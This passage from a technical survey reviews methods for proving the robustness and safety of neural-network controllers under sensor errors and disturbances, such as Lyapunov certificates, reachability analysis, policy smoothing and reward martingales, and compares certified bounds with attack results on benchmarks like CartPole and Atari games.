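| Trained | Trained | α,β-CROWN | 12.5 |

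The initial controller's certified area grew 67-fold without any change to the controller, and training the controller along with $V$ added only another 16%. Comparing two controllers by their certified areas therefore makes little sense unless both areas were computed by the same method, with equal effort spent on finding $V$.

For the trained controller, a gradient search found no violation of the conditions up to an area of 13.1, so the verifier came within about 5% of the most this $V$ could prove. The true safe area could exceed the certified area by more than that, because another $V$ might cover more. The controller also has two internal memory variables, and a pendulum state counts as certified if the proof covers it for even one setting of them.

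In a second experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues replaced the disturbance with an unknown error of up to 25% in the motor's response. The certified area was 8.1 after joint training. This error range includes a motor that is consistently up to 25% too strong or too weak, so the certificate also establishes a classical gain margin.

### Errors in the reading

The disturbances in these proofs act on the system rather than on the controller's observations. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analyze sensor errors directly. They work backwards from failure to find every state from which some allowed sequence of sensor errors leads to failure.

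Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance to the nearest failure state, with a negative sign inside the failure set. In discrete time, the method starts with $W_0 = \ell$ and repeats

$$W_{k+1}(x) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \min_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} W_k\bigl(f(x,\pi(x+\delta))\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

A state is unsafe within $k$ steps if $W_k(x)$ is zero or negative. In the one-variable example at $\varepsilon = 1$, errors can cause a failure within one step if $|x| > 0.8$, within two steps if $|x| > 0.4$, and within three steps from any state. $W_k$ satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation with distance to failure in place of reward. In continuous time, this equation becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which Lin and colleagues solve on a grid.

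Like the calculation of the strongest adversary, the method requires a fixed controller. For a simple controller, the method calculates the worst error at each state exactly. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN computes the range of actions that the allowed readings can produce, and the equation then uses the worst action in that range. This can make the unsafe set too large.

Lin and colleagues' first test is an aircraft with three state variables that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. It fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. They proved that it stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its intended start if every reading error is within limits that contain 99.68% of the errors observed in a simulator. With ten independent images per second, there would be a 47% chance of at least one error outside those limits in 20 seconds. Such an error would not necessarily cause a failure,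 but the proof would no longer apply.

The second test, also with three state variables, is a rover that drives around obstacles in the dark while its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. For comparison, the researchers simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid point, using the conventional planning controller that the rover's neural network imitates. The random runs missed many states from which the method found a sequence of errors leading to a collision. More runs would probably have helped little, because the estimates had settled after a tenth of them.

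Lin and colleagues also compared the method with NNV, a program that encloses reachable sets in simple shapes. Both analysed the same neural network with position errors of up to 0.5 metres in each direction and heading errors of up to 0.1 radians.

| Time horizon | Unsafe volume, Hamilton–Jacobi | Unsafe volume, NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
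| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

The volumes are in square metres times radians, and the whole space measures about 1,257. At 2.5 seconds, NNV could not rule out failure in 29% of the space, compared with 9% for the Hamilton–Jacobi method. The ratio between the two volumes rises with the horizon because NNV's overestimate accumulates from step to step. The comparison slightly favours the Hamilton–Jacobi method, because its numerical solution on a finite grid approximates the unsafe set and is not guaranteed to enclose all of it.

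### Unknown equations and random disturbances

All these proofs need equations for the system. If engineers have only an approximate model but can prove a limit on its error, they can treat the error as another disturbance. Wei and colleagues point out that the guarantee is then exactly as strong as that limit.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, derive the model from measurements. They assume the equations have the form $\dot x = A\,Z(x,u)$, where $Z$ is a known list of functions, such as $\sin x$ or $x^2$, and $A$ is a matrix of unknown coefficients. Enough varied, noise-free measurements determine $A$ exactly. With noisy measurements, $V$ has to fall for every $A$ consistent with the data. The list may contain functions that are absent from the system's true equations, but the guarantee no longer holds if the list omits a function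 that appears in them.

Another kind of proof guarantees a probability of success rather than success in the worst case. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) proves that a system with random disturbances of known distribution reaches a target without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least $p$. The proof uses a nonnegative function $V$ that is at most 1 at every starting state and at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state. $V$ must fall on average at every step until the system reaches the target or $V$ reaches $1/(1-p)$. Because $V$ starts at or below 1 and falls on average, it reaches $1/(1-p)$ with probability at most $1-p$, which gives the guarantee.

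For $p = 99.9999\%$, $V$ must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Verifying such a steep function requires an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead use the logarithm of $V$, which must rise only from 0 to 13.8. They verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%. These guarantees depend on the assumed distribution.

The number of state variables remains the main practical limit. Yang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues each verified systems with up to eight, including estimation errors, and the proofs for the largest systems took about nine hours each. Wei and colleagues use bounds on the curvature of $V$ as well as its slope. This halves the exponent in their worst-case estimate of the number of boxes to check, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

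### Controllers from ordinary reinforcement learning

Most of the Lyapunov results concern controllers that researchers trained to be provable, so they show what such training can achieve, not how robust an ordinary controller is. There is much less evidence about controllers trained without a certificate. Badings and colleagues start from a policy produced by any common reinforcement-learning algorithm, but they change it whenever the verifier finds a counterexample, so the guarantee covers only the final policy. In the obstacle test by Wendl and colleagues, only two of the four programs could verify the standard controller.

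Detailleur and colleagues come closer to verifying a finished network. Their controller has two hidden layers of five neurons each and imitates a conventional planning controller on a system with two state variables. They describe each ReLU, with input $z$ and output $y$, exactly by the polynomial conditions $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y-z) = 0$. They then search for a certificate among polynomials that are sums of squares and so are never negative. The method proved convergence from a region around the target, but only after a small change to the network, because the original did not output exactly zero at the target. Deciding stability is NP-hard in general even with a single neuron in the loop, so a method that works on small networks may not work on larger ones.

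Ordinary training rarely makes a network output exactly the action that holds the system at the target. In the one-variable example, a constant offset of 0.01 in $u$ makes the state settle at 0.02 instead of 0. This error is harmless, but it rules out any proof of convergence to 0. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the network's output at the target. This doesn't work for CartPole, because the controller has to push with the full 10 newtons at every step, so the system never comes to rest. One can prove at most that the state of the pole and cart stays within a small set. Invariant sets, reachability and the Hamilton–Jacobi method can all be used for this, since none requires the system to come to rest.

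## Certified lower bounds on return

A controller can take several wrong actions and still earn most of its reward. A proof that every action stays the same fails if even one action changes, however little reward is lost. A certificate on return allows individual actions to change and gives a lower bound on the reward for the whole episode under the worst attack within a given budget.

### Adding noise to every reading

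The best-known method changes the controller to make it easier to certify. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), the controller adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each variable of every reading before choosing an action. This is a form of randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification. If an adversary shifts a reading by much less than $\sigma$, the noisy readings that reach the network have almost the same distribution as before, so the network's behaviour cannot change much on average.

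Suppose that without an adversary the smoothed controller reaches some target return with probability at least $p$. Let the adversary's errors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{\lVert e_1\rVert_2^2 + \dots + \lVert e_T\rVert_2^2} \le B,$$

where $\lVert e_t\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the error at step $t$. The controller then still reaches the target with probability at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\bigr),$$

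where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For example, $p = 0.95$ gives $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 1.645$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $B = 0.2$, the guaranteed probability is $\Phi(0.645)$, or 0.74.

The proof for image classifiers does not apply directly to controllers. An attack on a classifier shifts the centre of the noise once, by a fixed amount. During an episode, the adversary can watch the controller's actions, infer something about the noise already drawn, and adapt its later errors, so the noisy readings under attack no longer follow a Gaussian distribution.

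Kumar and colleagues first show that some deterministic adversary does at least as much damage as any random one. They then use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, to find the most vulnerable combination of task and controller. For Gaussian noise, the damage in this worst case depends only on the total length of the error, whatever its direction or timing. The proof can therefore work backwards from the last step, merging each error into the one before it until the whole budget falls on one variable of the first reading. Success then requires a single Gaussian variable to stay below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The adversary raises this variable by $B$, which gives the formula.

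The bound is exact for a one-step game in which the controller wins if one noisy variable is below a threshold. No formula can therefore improve on it without assumptions about the task, which is why Kumar and colleagues call their certificate tight. For a particular controller on CartPole, the true worst case may be much better than the bound.

### How the budget grows with the horizon

The budget $B$ covers the whole episode, whereas $\varepsilon$ usually limits the error in each variable at each step. If all $d$ variables can err by $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, the certificate needs $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{dT}$. The table applies this to CartPole's four variables with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p = 0.95$.

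| Steps | Total budget $B$ | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

At the error of 0.05 that Venkatesh and colleagues tested, the budget $B$ for 200 steps is 1.41, and the guaranteed probability is practically zero. Bringing $B/\sigma$ back to 1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 radians to the pole angle, which would make the reading useless.

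Even $\sigma = 0.2$ is a lot of noise for CartPole, because it equals 11.5° of pole angle and the episode ends at 12°. Kumar and colleagues train their controllers with the same noise, and their main version receives the last five readings, so it can average out some of the noise. The best $\sigma$ depends on the budget $B$. If doubling $\sigma$ to 0.4 lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.80, the guarantee falls from 0.74 to 0.63 at $B = 0.2$ but rises from 0.36 to 0.44 at $B = 0.4$.

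The certificate applies only to the controller that adds the noise, and the original controller may be much more fragile.

### From a probability to an average return

On CartPole, the average return is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the pole is still up. Kumar and colleagues estimate these probabilities from 10,000 noisy episodes, reduce each one to allow for sampling error, apply the formula and add up the results to get a bound that holds with 95% confidence. In other tasks they do the same with the probabilities of exceeding each possible return, using a general inequality that bounds all the sampling errors at once. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes a lower bound on the average return directly by optimisation.

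Sampling error limits what this method can certify even for a perfect controller. Suppose a controller keeps the pole up for all 200 steps in all 10,000 noisy episodes. Its certified average return is then approximately:

| Budget | Separate estimate for each step | General inequality |
|---|---|---|
| $B = \sigma$ | 197 | 177 |
| $B = 2\sigma$ | 175 | 117 |
| $B = 3\sigma$ | 112 | 43 |

A low certified return at a large budget may therefore reflect the number of test episodes as well as the controller.

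### Certified and attacked returns

Kumar and colleagues compared their certificates with an attack designed for a total budget. The attack changes an action only when the controller's value estimates indicate that doing so would lower the return by more than a set amount, and it saves the rest of the budget for later. On CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, ordinary controllers under this attack had lower returns than the smoothed controllers are guaranteed under any attack within the budget. The certificates are therefore strong enough to show an advantage over no defence.

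The smoothed controllers earned far higher returns under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues say they can't tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack is weak. Smoothed controllers are hard to attack because they choose each action using a single random draw of noise. An attack may make the wrong action look better on average, but the noise drawn at that step can still lead the controller to the right one.

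On a full game of Pong, which runs until one side has scored 21 goals, the certificate guaranteed less than ordinary controllers earned under attack. The formula is based on a worst case in which a single error can ruin all future reward. Rounds of Pong are nearly independent, so an error usually affects only the current round. The formula doesn't account for this, so the guarantee gets looser as the game gets longer. CartPole is between these cases, since a fallen pole ends all reward but the controller can recover from most single errors.

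### CROP: certificates for single actions and whole episodes

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, compute certificates for Q-learning controllers in three ways. One covers single actions. The controller averages each action's estimated value over many noisy copies of the reading and takes the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that possible values run from 0 to 1. The action cannot change under any error of Euclidean length up to

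$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr].$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.60$ and $q_2 = 0.55$, this radius is 0.0064, or 0.0032 in each of the four CartPole readings when the errors are equal in size. More noise increases the factor $\sigma/2$ but usually brings the two averages closer together, so the radius may grow or shrink.

This controller needs many evaluations for each action, whereas those of Kumar and colleagues draw noise once per decision. With 10,000 noisy copies, one decision in the video games took two to nine seconds on the researchers' machines.

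In Pong, the radius was large as the ball approached the controller's paddle and small when the ball was away. The radius was therefore often small when the action hardly mattered, as it is near CartPole's upright position.

To bound the return over a whole episode, Wu and colleagues first treat it as a function of the full sequence of errors. Adding noise limits how quickly the average return can change as the errors change, which gives a lower bound on that average. This bound is very loose. In the CartPole example, with an error of 0.01 and 200 steps, it subtracts 226 from the average return, which is at most 200. A bound on the median is much tighter, and in the same example it guarantees a median return of 200 whenever at least 92.2% of the noisy episodes reach 200.

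Wu and colleagues state that neither bound covers an adversary who adapts during the episode, because their proof assumes the errors are fixed in advance. For the median, a theorem by Kumar and colleagues leads to the same formula and allows the adversary to adapt.

The remaining method searches a tree of possible episodes. It starts with the unattacked episode and gradually raises the allowed error. Whenever the error exceeds the radius of an action at some state, the search adds a branch for the alternative action and follows the system from there. The lowest return on any branch is the certified return for that starting state. The method needs a deterministic system. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and some searches took four to five days.

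On CartPole, the certified return from the tree search exactly matched the return under a gradient attack except at large budgets, but the test covered only ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. Even a controller stuck on one action keeps the pole up for about nine steps, so no attack could lower the return by much. The match is therefore very weak evidence that the bound would stay tight over a full episode.

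The confidence in the tree search can also be low. Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error at each state and give the overall confidence as $0.95^N$, where $N$ is the number of explored states at which the adversary could change the action. The overall confidence falls below 50% when $N$ reaches 14, and a ten-step tree with two actions can contain up to 1,023 such states. They expect $N$ to be small in practice. Allowing a much smaller chance of error at each state would largely fix the low confidence, but would make the radii slightly smaller.

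The three certificates ranked the nine training methods on CartPole differently. CARRL, which takes the action whose value has the highest verified lower bound, did better on the single-action certificates when the noise was large, but RADIAL sometimes beat it on the certificates for return. GradDQN, a form of adversarial training, tolerated large noise well but had the lowest return bound in the tree search. Some methods had the same return under attack but very different certified returns. Either the attack did not expose real differences between these controllers, or the certificates were looser for some than for others.

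### CAMP: training for a better certificate

Kumar and colleagues prepare a controller for smoothing only by adding noise during training. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, also train it to have a larger certified radius. The radius for a single action grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values, so their method penalises gaps below a target size:

$$\max\bigl\{0,\ \eta - [Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)]\bigr\},$$

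where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the actions with the two highest values and $\eta$ is the target.

Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its values, so Wang and colleagues use two networks. A reference network learns the task by ordinary Q-learning with noisy readings. A second network learns to imitate the reference network's choice of action, while the penalty widens the second network's gaps. On CartPole, this increased the training time from about half an hour to about an hour.

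Wang and colleagues computed certificates with Kumar and colleagues' method, using 10,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. On CartPole, CAMP gave higher certified returns than training with noise alone at every noise level and budget. The gain was largest with five readings as input and $\sigma = 0.4$, where CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0.

The smallest gap between the two Q-values over 10,000 games was zero for controllers trained with noise alone and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. Gaps this small protect against almost no error, so the higher certified returns probably come from wider gaps in typical states. This is consistent with the certificate, which doesn't require every decision to be robust.

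In tests with two gradient attacks, the controllers achieved higher returns than their certificates guaranteed. Wang and colleagues say this is because the certificate is a lower bound for the worst case, and because the attacks use their budget from the first step onwards instead of saving it for when an error would do the most harm. The attacks' poor timing is probably a serious weakness on CartPole, because the pole starts nearly upright, where a wrong push does little harm.

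CAMP controllers also did better than the others in most of the tests with attacks, so the attack results mostly matched the certificates on which training method was more robust. This was clearest in a driving simulator, where controllers trained with noise alone lost much of their return at a total budget of 0.4, while CAMP controllers trained with noise were unaffected. But these comparisons cover few training methods, and Wang and colleagues describe the attacks as inefficient.

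### Guarantees for the worst episodes

Risk-sensitive measures give more weight to the worst episodes than the average return does, for example by averaging only the worst tenth. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (September 2026) extends certificates to such objectives.

The smoothing formula shows why such a guarantee is harder to obtain. Suppose that 98% of a smoothed controller's noisy episodes earn 200 and the rest earn nothing. Ignoring sampling error, the formula gives these lower bounds:

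| Budget | Share of episodes earning 200 | Average return | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 196 | 160 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 94% | 188 | 80 |
| $\sigma$ | 85% | 171 | 0 |

At $B = \sigma$, the certified average is still 87% of the controller's return without an attack, but the certificate does not rule out zero return in all of the worst tenth of episodes. A certified average therefore cannot replace a safety proof where every failure is serious.

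### CAROL: propagating sets through a learned model

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) introduces CAROL, a training method that certifies a lower bound on return without adding noise to the controller's readings. CAROL learns a model of the system and passes the set of all allowed readings through the controller and the model. The resulting bound holds for every reading in the set, and training raises it along with the ordinary return. The certificate applies to the real system only if the learned model's error is also bounded.

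On simulated robots, CAROL's controllers had much higher certified returns than other controllers trained for robustness, but only comparable returns under attack. Training may have made the controllers easier to analyse without making them much harder to attack, as may also have happened in the set-based training of Wendl and colleagues. Alternatively, CAROL's controllers may be more robust, and the attacks were too weak to show it. In either case, the certified returns did not predict how the controllers ranked under attack.

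### Reward martingales

If the readings contain only random noise with a known distribution, one can bound the average return from both sides. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, do this with a function $h$ that assigns a number to each state. For an upper bound, every state $s$ before the end of the episode has to satisfy

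$$r + \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(s')\bigr] \le h(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the present step, $s'$ is the next state and the average is over the noise. The reward earned so far plus $h$ then never rises on average. If $h$ is zero whenever the episode ends, the average return from $s$ cannot exceed $h(s)$. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound. (In practice $h$ only has to stay close to zero at the end, and the bounds allow for the difference.)

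Suppose a task pays 1 per step and ends after each step with probability 0.1, so its average return is 10. Setting $h = 12$ before the task ends satisfies the condition for an upper bound, because $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$, which is below 12. Setting $h = 8$ satisfies the reversed condition, for a lower bound, because $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, which is above 8. With $h = 10$, both conditions hold with equality, so both bounds equal the average return.

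Zhi and colleagues train a neural network as $h$ and check the condition at the points of a grid. To cover the states between the points, they add a margin based on how quickly $h$, the controller and the system can change. If the check fails, they train again with the violating states and a finer grid.

Zhi and colleagues tested the bounds on four tasks, including CartPole and B1, a system with two state variables. For each of several starting states, they compared the bounds with the average return of 200 simulated episodes. In the plots for CartPole and B1, the bounds closely enclosed the simulated averages under both Gaussian and uniform noise, but the size of the gaps is not stated. Finding the upper bound took about 35 minutes for an ordinary CartPole controller with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 minutes for B1 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

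The close fit is partly a result of the training. Zhi and colleagues simulated 200 episodes from different starts, then penalised upper bounds more than 0.1 above the best return they had seen and lower bounds more than 0.1 below the worst. Without this penalty the bounds were visibly looser. Because the training used the simulated returns, the fit is not an independent prediction of them. This does not invalidate the bounds, because $h$ still has to pass the check afterwards.

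The check's safety allowance isn't justified on CartPole, because it assumes that the controller's action changes gradually with the reading, and a CartPole controller switches abruptly between two opposite pushes. Averaging over the noise smooths out these jumps, so a valid allowance may exist, but the paper's formula doesn't provide one.

Zhi and colleagues also bound the probability that an episode's return falls far outside the certified range. The printed proof wrongly limits the change over a whole episode by the change in a single step, although many small changes can add up. The standard inequality for such sums divides the exponent by the number of steps, which would make the bound much weaker in long episodes. The bounds on the average return do not depend on this argument.

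None of these bounds covers an adversary, who can choose the most harmful noise value at every step. To cover one, the lower-bound condition would have to replace the average of $h(s')$ with its minimum over all allowed errors, which would make the condition an inequality version of the worst-case Bellman equation.

### Statistical verification

Statistical model checking makes a weaker claim but needs only the ability to run the system. Like the random tests on CartPole and Pendulum, it uses independent trials to bound the probability of a violation. SMC-ES (2026) applies this approach to learned controllers. If the true probability of a violation were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no violations in 459 trials would be at most $0.99^{459}$, which is just under 1%. After 459 trials without a violation, the tester can therefore be 99% confident that the probability is below 1%. The number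 of trials needed does not depend on how many state variables the system has.

Unlike a worst-case proof, this limit doesn't cover an adversary. In the invented network with 50 slivers of wrong actions, 459 uniformly random readings would have a 98% chance of missing every sliver, but an adversary could reach one from every state.

Randomised smoothing connects the two kinds of claim. Suppose the noise in the 459 clean trials is Gaussian and added by the controller itself. The tester then has 99% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99, and the formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees a success probability of at least 0.91 against any adversary with a total budget of $B = \sigma$. This guarantee holds because the controller keeps adding the noise in use, and the adversary must choose each error before seeing the noise the controller will add to it.

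## Verified margins set against measured robustness on the same controllers

Few researchers have both proved a bound for a controller and attacked that same controller. Proved bounds and attack results agree most closely on CartPole, where Krish and colleagues computed the smallest sensor error that can make the controller fail within 15 steps, then checked how close three published attacks came to it. They agree much less on larger systems, often because the proof and the test measure different things.

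### Finding the smallest harmful error

Krish and colleagues' method builds a tree rooted at the starting state. Each branch is an action, and a simulator computes the state it leads to. At each state, the controller's normal choice of action requires no sensor error. For every other action, a neural network verifier uses bisection to find the smallest sensor error that makes the controller choose it, to within 0.01% of the sensor range.

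The budget limits each reading separately, so the noise needed for a whole sequence of actions is the largest error at any of its steps. If $\rho_t$ is the smallest error that produces the sequence's action at step $t$, the true margin from this starting state is

$$m = \min_{\text{failing sequences}} \; \max_{t} \; \rho_t .$$

Suppose three sequences make the pole fall, and they require errors of (0, 2.1, 0.3), (1.2, 0, 1.6) and (0.4, 0.2, 3.0) percent. The largest error in each is 2.1%, 1.6% and 3.0%, respectively, and the margin is the smallest of these, 1.6%.

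The search always extends the sequence that has needed the least noise so far. When it reaches a failed state, it has already followed every sequence that needs less noise without finding a failure, which proves that no smaller amount of noise can cause one.

The formula also helps explain why the smallest single-decision margin along a run can be far too pessimistic. A tiny error may flip one decision, but a failing sequence usually needs several flips, and the margin is the size of the error needed for the hardest one. No single-step error caused a failure in any of the four systems that Krish and colleagues tested. On CartPole, most minimum-noise sequences needed errors at fewer than half the steps, and the largest error tended to come near the fall.

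### Attacks compared with the proved minimum

The smallest harmful noise on CartPole was 1.6% of each sensor's range. That allows errors of up to 0.077 m in the cart's position, 0.0134 radians (0.8°) in the pole's angle, 0.16 m/s in the cart's velocity and 0.16 rad/s in the pole's angular velocity.

Krish and colleagues compared this minimum with three attacks. The Strategic Attack waits until the controller strongly prefers one action over another, then uses gradient steps to change the reading. The Critical Point Attack uses a predictive model to choose which consecutive steps to attack. The third is the learned adversary Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. The table gives the noise at which each attack first succeeded in 50 trials, and the noise at which it always succeeded.

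| Attack | First success | Success in every trial | Proved minimum divided by first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% | 0.97 |
| Critical Point | 13.2% | 18.5% | 0.12 |
| Strategic | 14.7% | 23.9% | 0.11 |

No attack succeeded below the proved minimum, as a valid bound requires. The learned adversary came within about 3% of it, so the bound is also tight for this controller.

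The search finds the true margin almost exactly, so the ratios for the other two attacks are low because those attacks are weak. A researcher who had only the Strategic Attack would have computed a ratio of 0.11 and might have blamed the proof. Both heuristic attacks generally changed about eight readings, whereas the learned adversary changed all 15. But the search found failing sequences with as few as six changed readings, so attacking only part of the run probably didn't make the heuristics weak.

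The guarantee covers one starting state at a time. To study a set of starting states, Krish and colleagues repeat the search from many of them and keep the lowest result, but a state they did not sample might be more fragile. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, they chose starting states with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick each new state. The lowest result it found was 0.65%, although a uniform grid had found 0.63%.

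The proof also covers only 15 steps, and the margin over a full 500-step episode could be much smaller than 1.6%. There are 32,768 possible sequences of 15 left or right pushes, and each further step doubles the number. The search doesn't have to follow them all, but it still becomes impractical for long runs. The proof also depends on its verifier, nnenum, which had dozens of faulty results in the 2026 competition.

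The method works only for controllers that choose from a list of actions. For a task in which one aircraft joins another in formation, Krish and colleagues trained a version of the controller with 16 possible actions and found failures at 7.1% noise. They then fed the same false readings to a controller with continuous actions. The two aircraft came close but did not collide in any trial. The search had chosen the errors for the 16-action controller, so this result doesn't show that the continuous controller is more robust.

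Exact margins such as this one, or the 0.833 in the one-variable example, are rare. Krish and colleagues compared the attacks on only one CartPole controller, so their result shows that a margin can be tight but not whether margins rank controllers correctly.

### Certified decisions and scores in video games

Zhang and colleagues (2020) report both verified and measured robustness for Q-learning controllers that play video games. They use convex relaxation to compute action certification rates, the shares of decisions proved unchanged when each pixel changes by at most one brightness level. The table compares controllers trained with the two versions of the smoothness regulariser.

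| Game | Gradient search: return without / with attack | Rate | Convex relaxation: return without / with attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 21 | 0 | 21 / 21 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 0 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 0.475 |

On Pong, the controller trained with gradient search kept a perfect score under attack, while the ordinary controller lost every point under the same attack. The proof certified none of either controller's decisions, so a certification rate of zero is compatible with both the best and the worst score. Li and colleagues (2024) also found a perfect Pong score with a rate of zero, using two different attacks.

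The proof may be too weak for this network, since convex relaxation tends to give loose bounds when training did not keep them tight. Alternatively, errors within the budget may change some of the controller's actions without lowering its score. Counting the actions the attack changed would help separate these explanations, because many changed actions with no drop in score would support the second.

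A rate of 1 is much more informative, because it guarantees the return of the whole episode for that starting condition. Below 1, this guarantee disappears quickly, because with $n$ uncertified decisions and $k$ possible actions at each, the worst case could lie in any of $k^n$ episodes. (The paper's appendix prints this as $n^k$.) Twenty uncertified decisions with two options each give more than a million episodes. On RoadRunner, more than half of the decisions lacked a certificate, yet the controller lost no return under attack.

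Li and colleagues (2025) give rates for several more controllers. The table covers five training methods on Freeway and RoadRunner and includes the lower of each controller's returns under two attacks. WocaR trains a controller to do well on an estimate of its worst-case return.

| Training | Freeway: rate | Freeway: return under attack | RoadRunner: rate | RoadRunner: return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
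| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulariser, gradient search | 0.250 | 21.1 | 0 | 20,482 |
| Regulariser, convex relaxation | 1.000 | 30.0 | 0.819 | 44,960 |
| RADIAL | 0.998 | 33.3 | 0.994 | 45,990 |
| WocaR | 0.992 | 31.0 | 0.956 | 45,636 |

The rate separates the three robust controllers from the two fragile ones in both games, but it doesn't reliably rank the robust ones. On Freeway, the robust controller with the highest rate has the lowest return of the three under attack. It also scored 30.0 without an attack, so its low return reflects slightly worse play rather than greater fragility. On RoadRunner, both measures rank the three in the same order, but their returns differ by less than the spread reported for each.

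The division between high and low rates also matches the training method. All three controllers with high rates were trained with convex relaxation, which made their networks easier to verify. Training without relaxation can produce similar robustness in tests. When both used gradient search, Li and colleagues' own method earned 110% more than the regulariser under attack on RoadRunner, close to the controllers trained with relaxation.

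Rates from different papers are hard to compare. For the regulariser with convex relaxation on RoadRunner, the rate was 0.475 in the 2020 results and 0.819 in 2025, although the return under attack was almost the same. The two rates may come from different trained copies of the controller or from different ways of computing the bounds.

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead prove a limit on how far an allowed error can move the action. On five simulated tasks, this limit was a few times smaller for their regularised DDPG controllers than for ordinary ones, and the regularised controllers also earned more reward under attack on all five. Because their training directly penalised changes in the action, this agreement is weak evidence that the limit would rank the robustness of controllers trained without that penalty.

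### Verified steps and observed safety

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) compare proofs and tests for six training methods on five driving and drone tasks. The controllers always read the true state, so the results concern starting states, not sensor noise.

The researchers represented the system's dynamics with a ReLU network. Chaining the controller and this network $K$ times gives one deep network that maps a starting state to the state $K$ steps later. The verifier α,β-CROWN encloses the reachable states in boxes and checks whether a box touches an unsafe region. The verified horizon is the largest number of steps for which the verifier can prove safety from every starting state in a chosen set. For the tests, they sampled ten million starting states and recorded the share from which the controller stayed safe.

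In the most difficult task, a drone with 12 state variables flies in three dimensions and has to avoid five obstacles. The first five methods in the table are existing safe reinforcement learning methods. VSRL, the researchers' own method, trains the controller to be verifiable.

| Method | Verified horizon | Proved safe for 15 steps | Observed safe for 15 steps | Observed safe for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
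| PPO-Lag | 3 steps | 0% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| PPO-PID | 3 steps | 0% | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| CAP | 4 steps | 0% | 63.6% | 59.2% |
| MBPPO | 1 step | 41.1% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| RESPO | 1 step | 0% | 65.7% | 21.3% |
| VSRL | 15 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Among the five existing methods, CAP had the longest verified horizon, four steps, but its controller became unsafe in over 40% of the test episodes. The PPO-PID controller had a shorter verified horizon, three steps, but became unsafe less than a third as often, in just under 12% of episodes.

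Verified horizons and measured failure rates can rank controllers differently even when the bounds are exact. The true horizon ends as soon as any starting state leads to a failure, whereas the test measures how many starting states ever do. Suppose one controller first fails at step 5 and eventually fails from 41% of starting states, while another first fails at step 4 but eventually fails from only 12%. An exact proof would give the first controller the longer horizon, even though it fails from more starting states.

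How the methods rank also depends on which certificate is used. MBPPO ties for the shortest verified horizon, one step, but it is the only existing method for which the verifier could prove 15 steps of safety from a substantial part of the starting set. It therefore ranks first among the five on 15-step safety, but third in the 500-step tests.

Rank correlations summarise how well the verified horizon predicted observed safety over 500 steps. A value of 1 means that the controllers rank in the same order on both measures, and −1 means that the order is reversed. The following values come from the paper's published results and exclude a lane-following task because all five existing methods had the same observed safety there, 99.9%.

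| Task | Five existing methods | With VSRL added |
|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | −0.87 | −0.06 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 0.26 | 0.59 |

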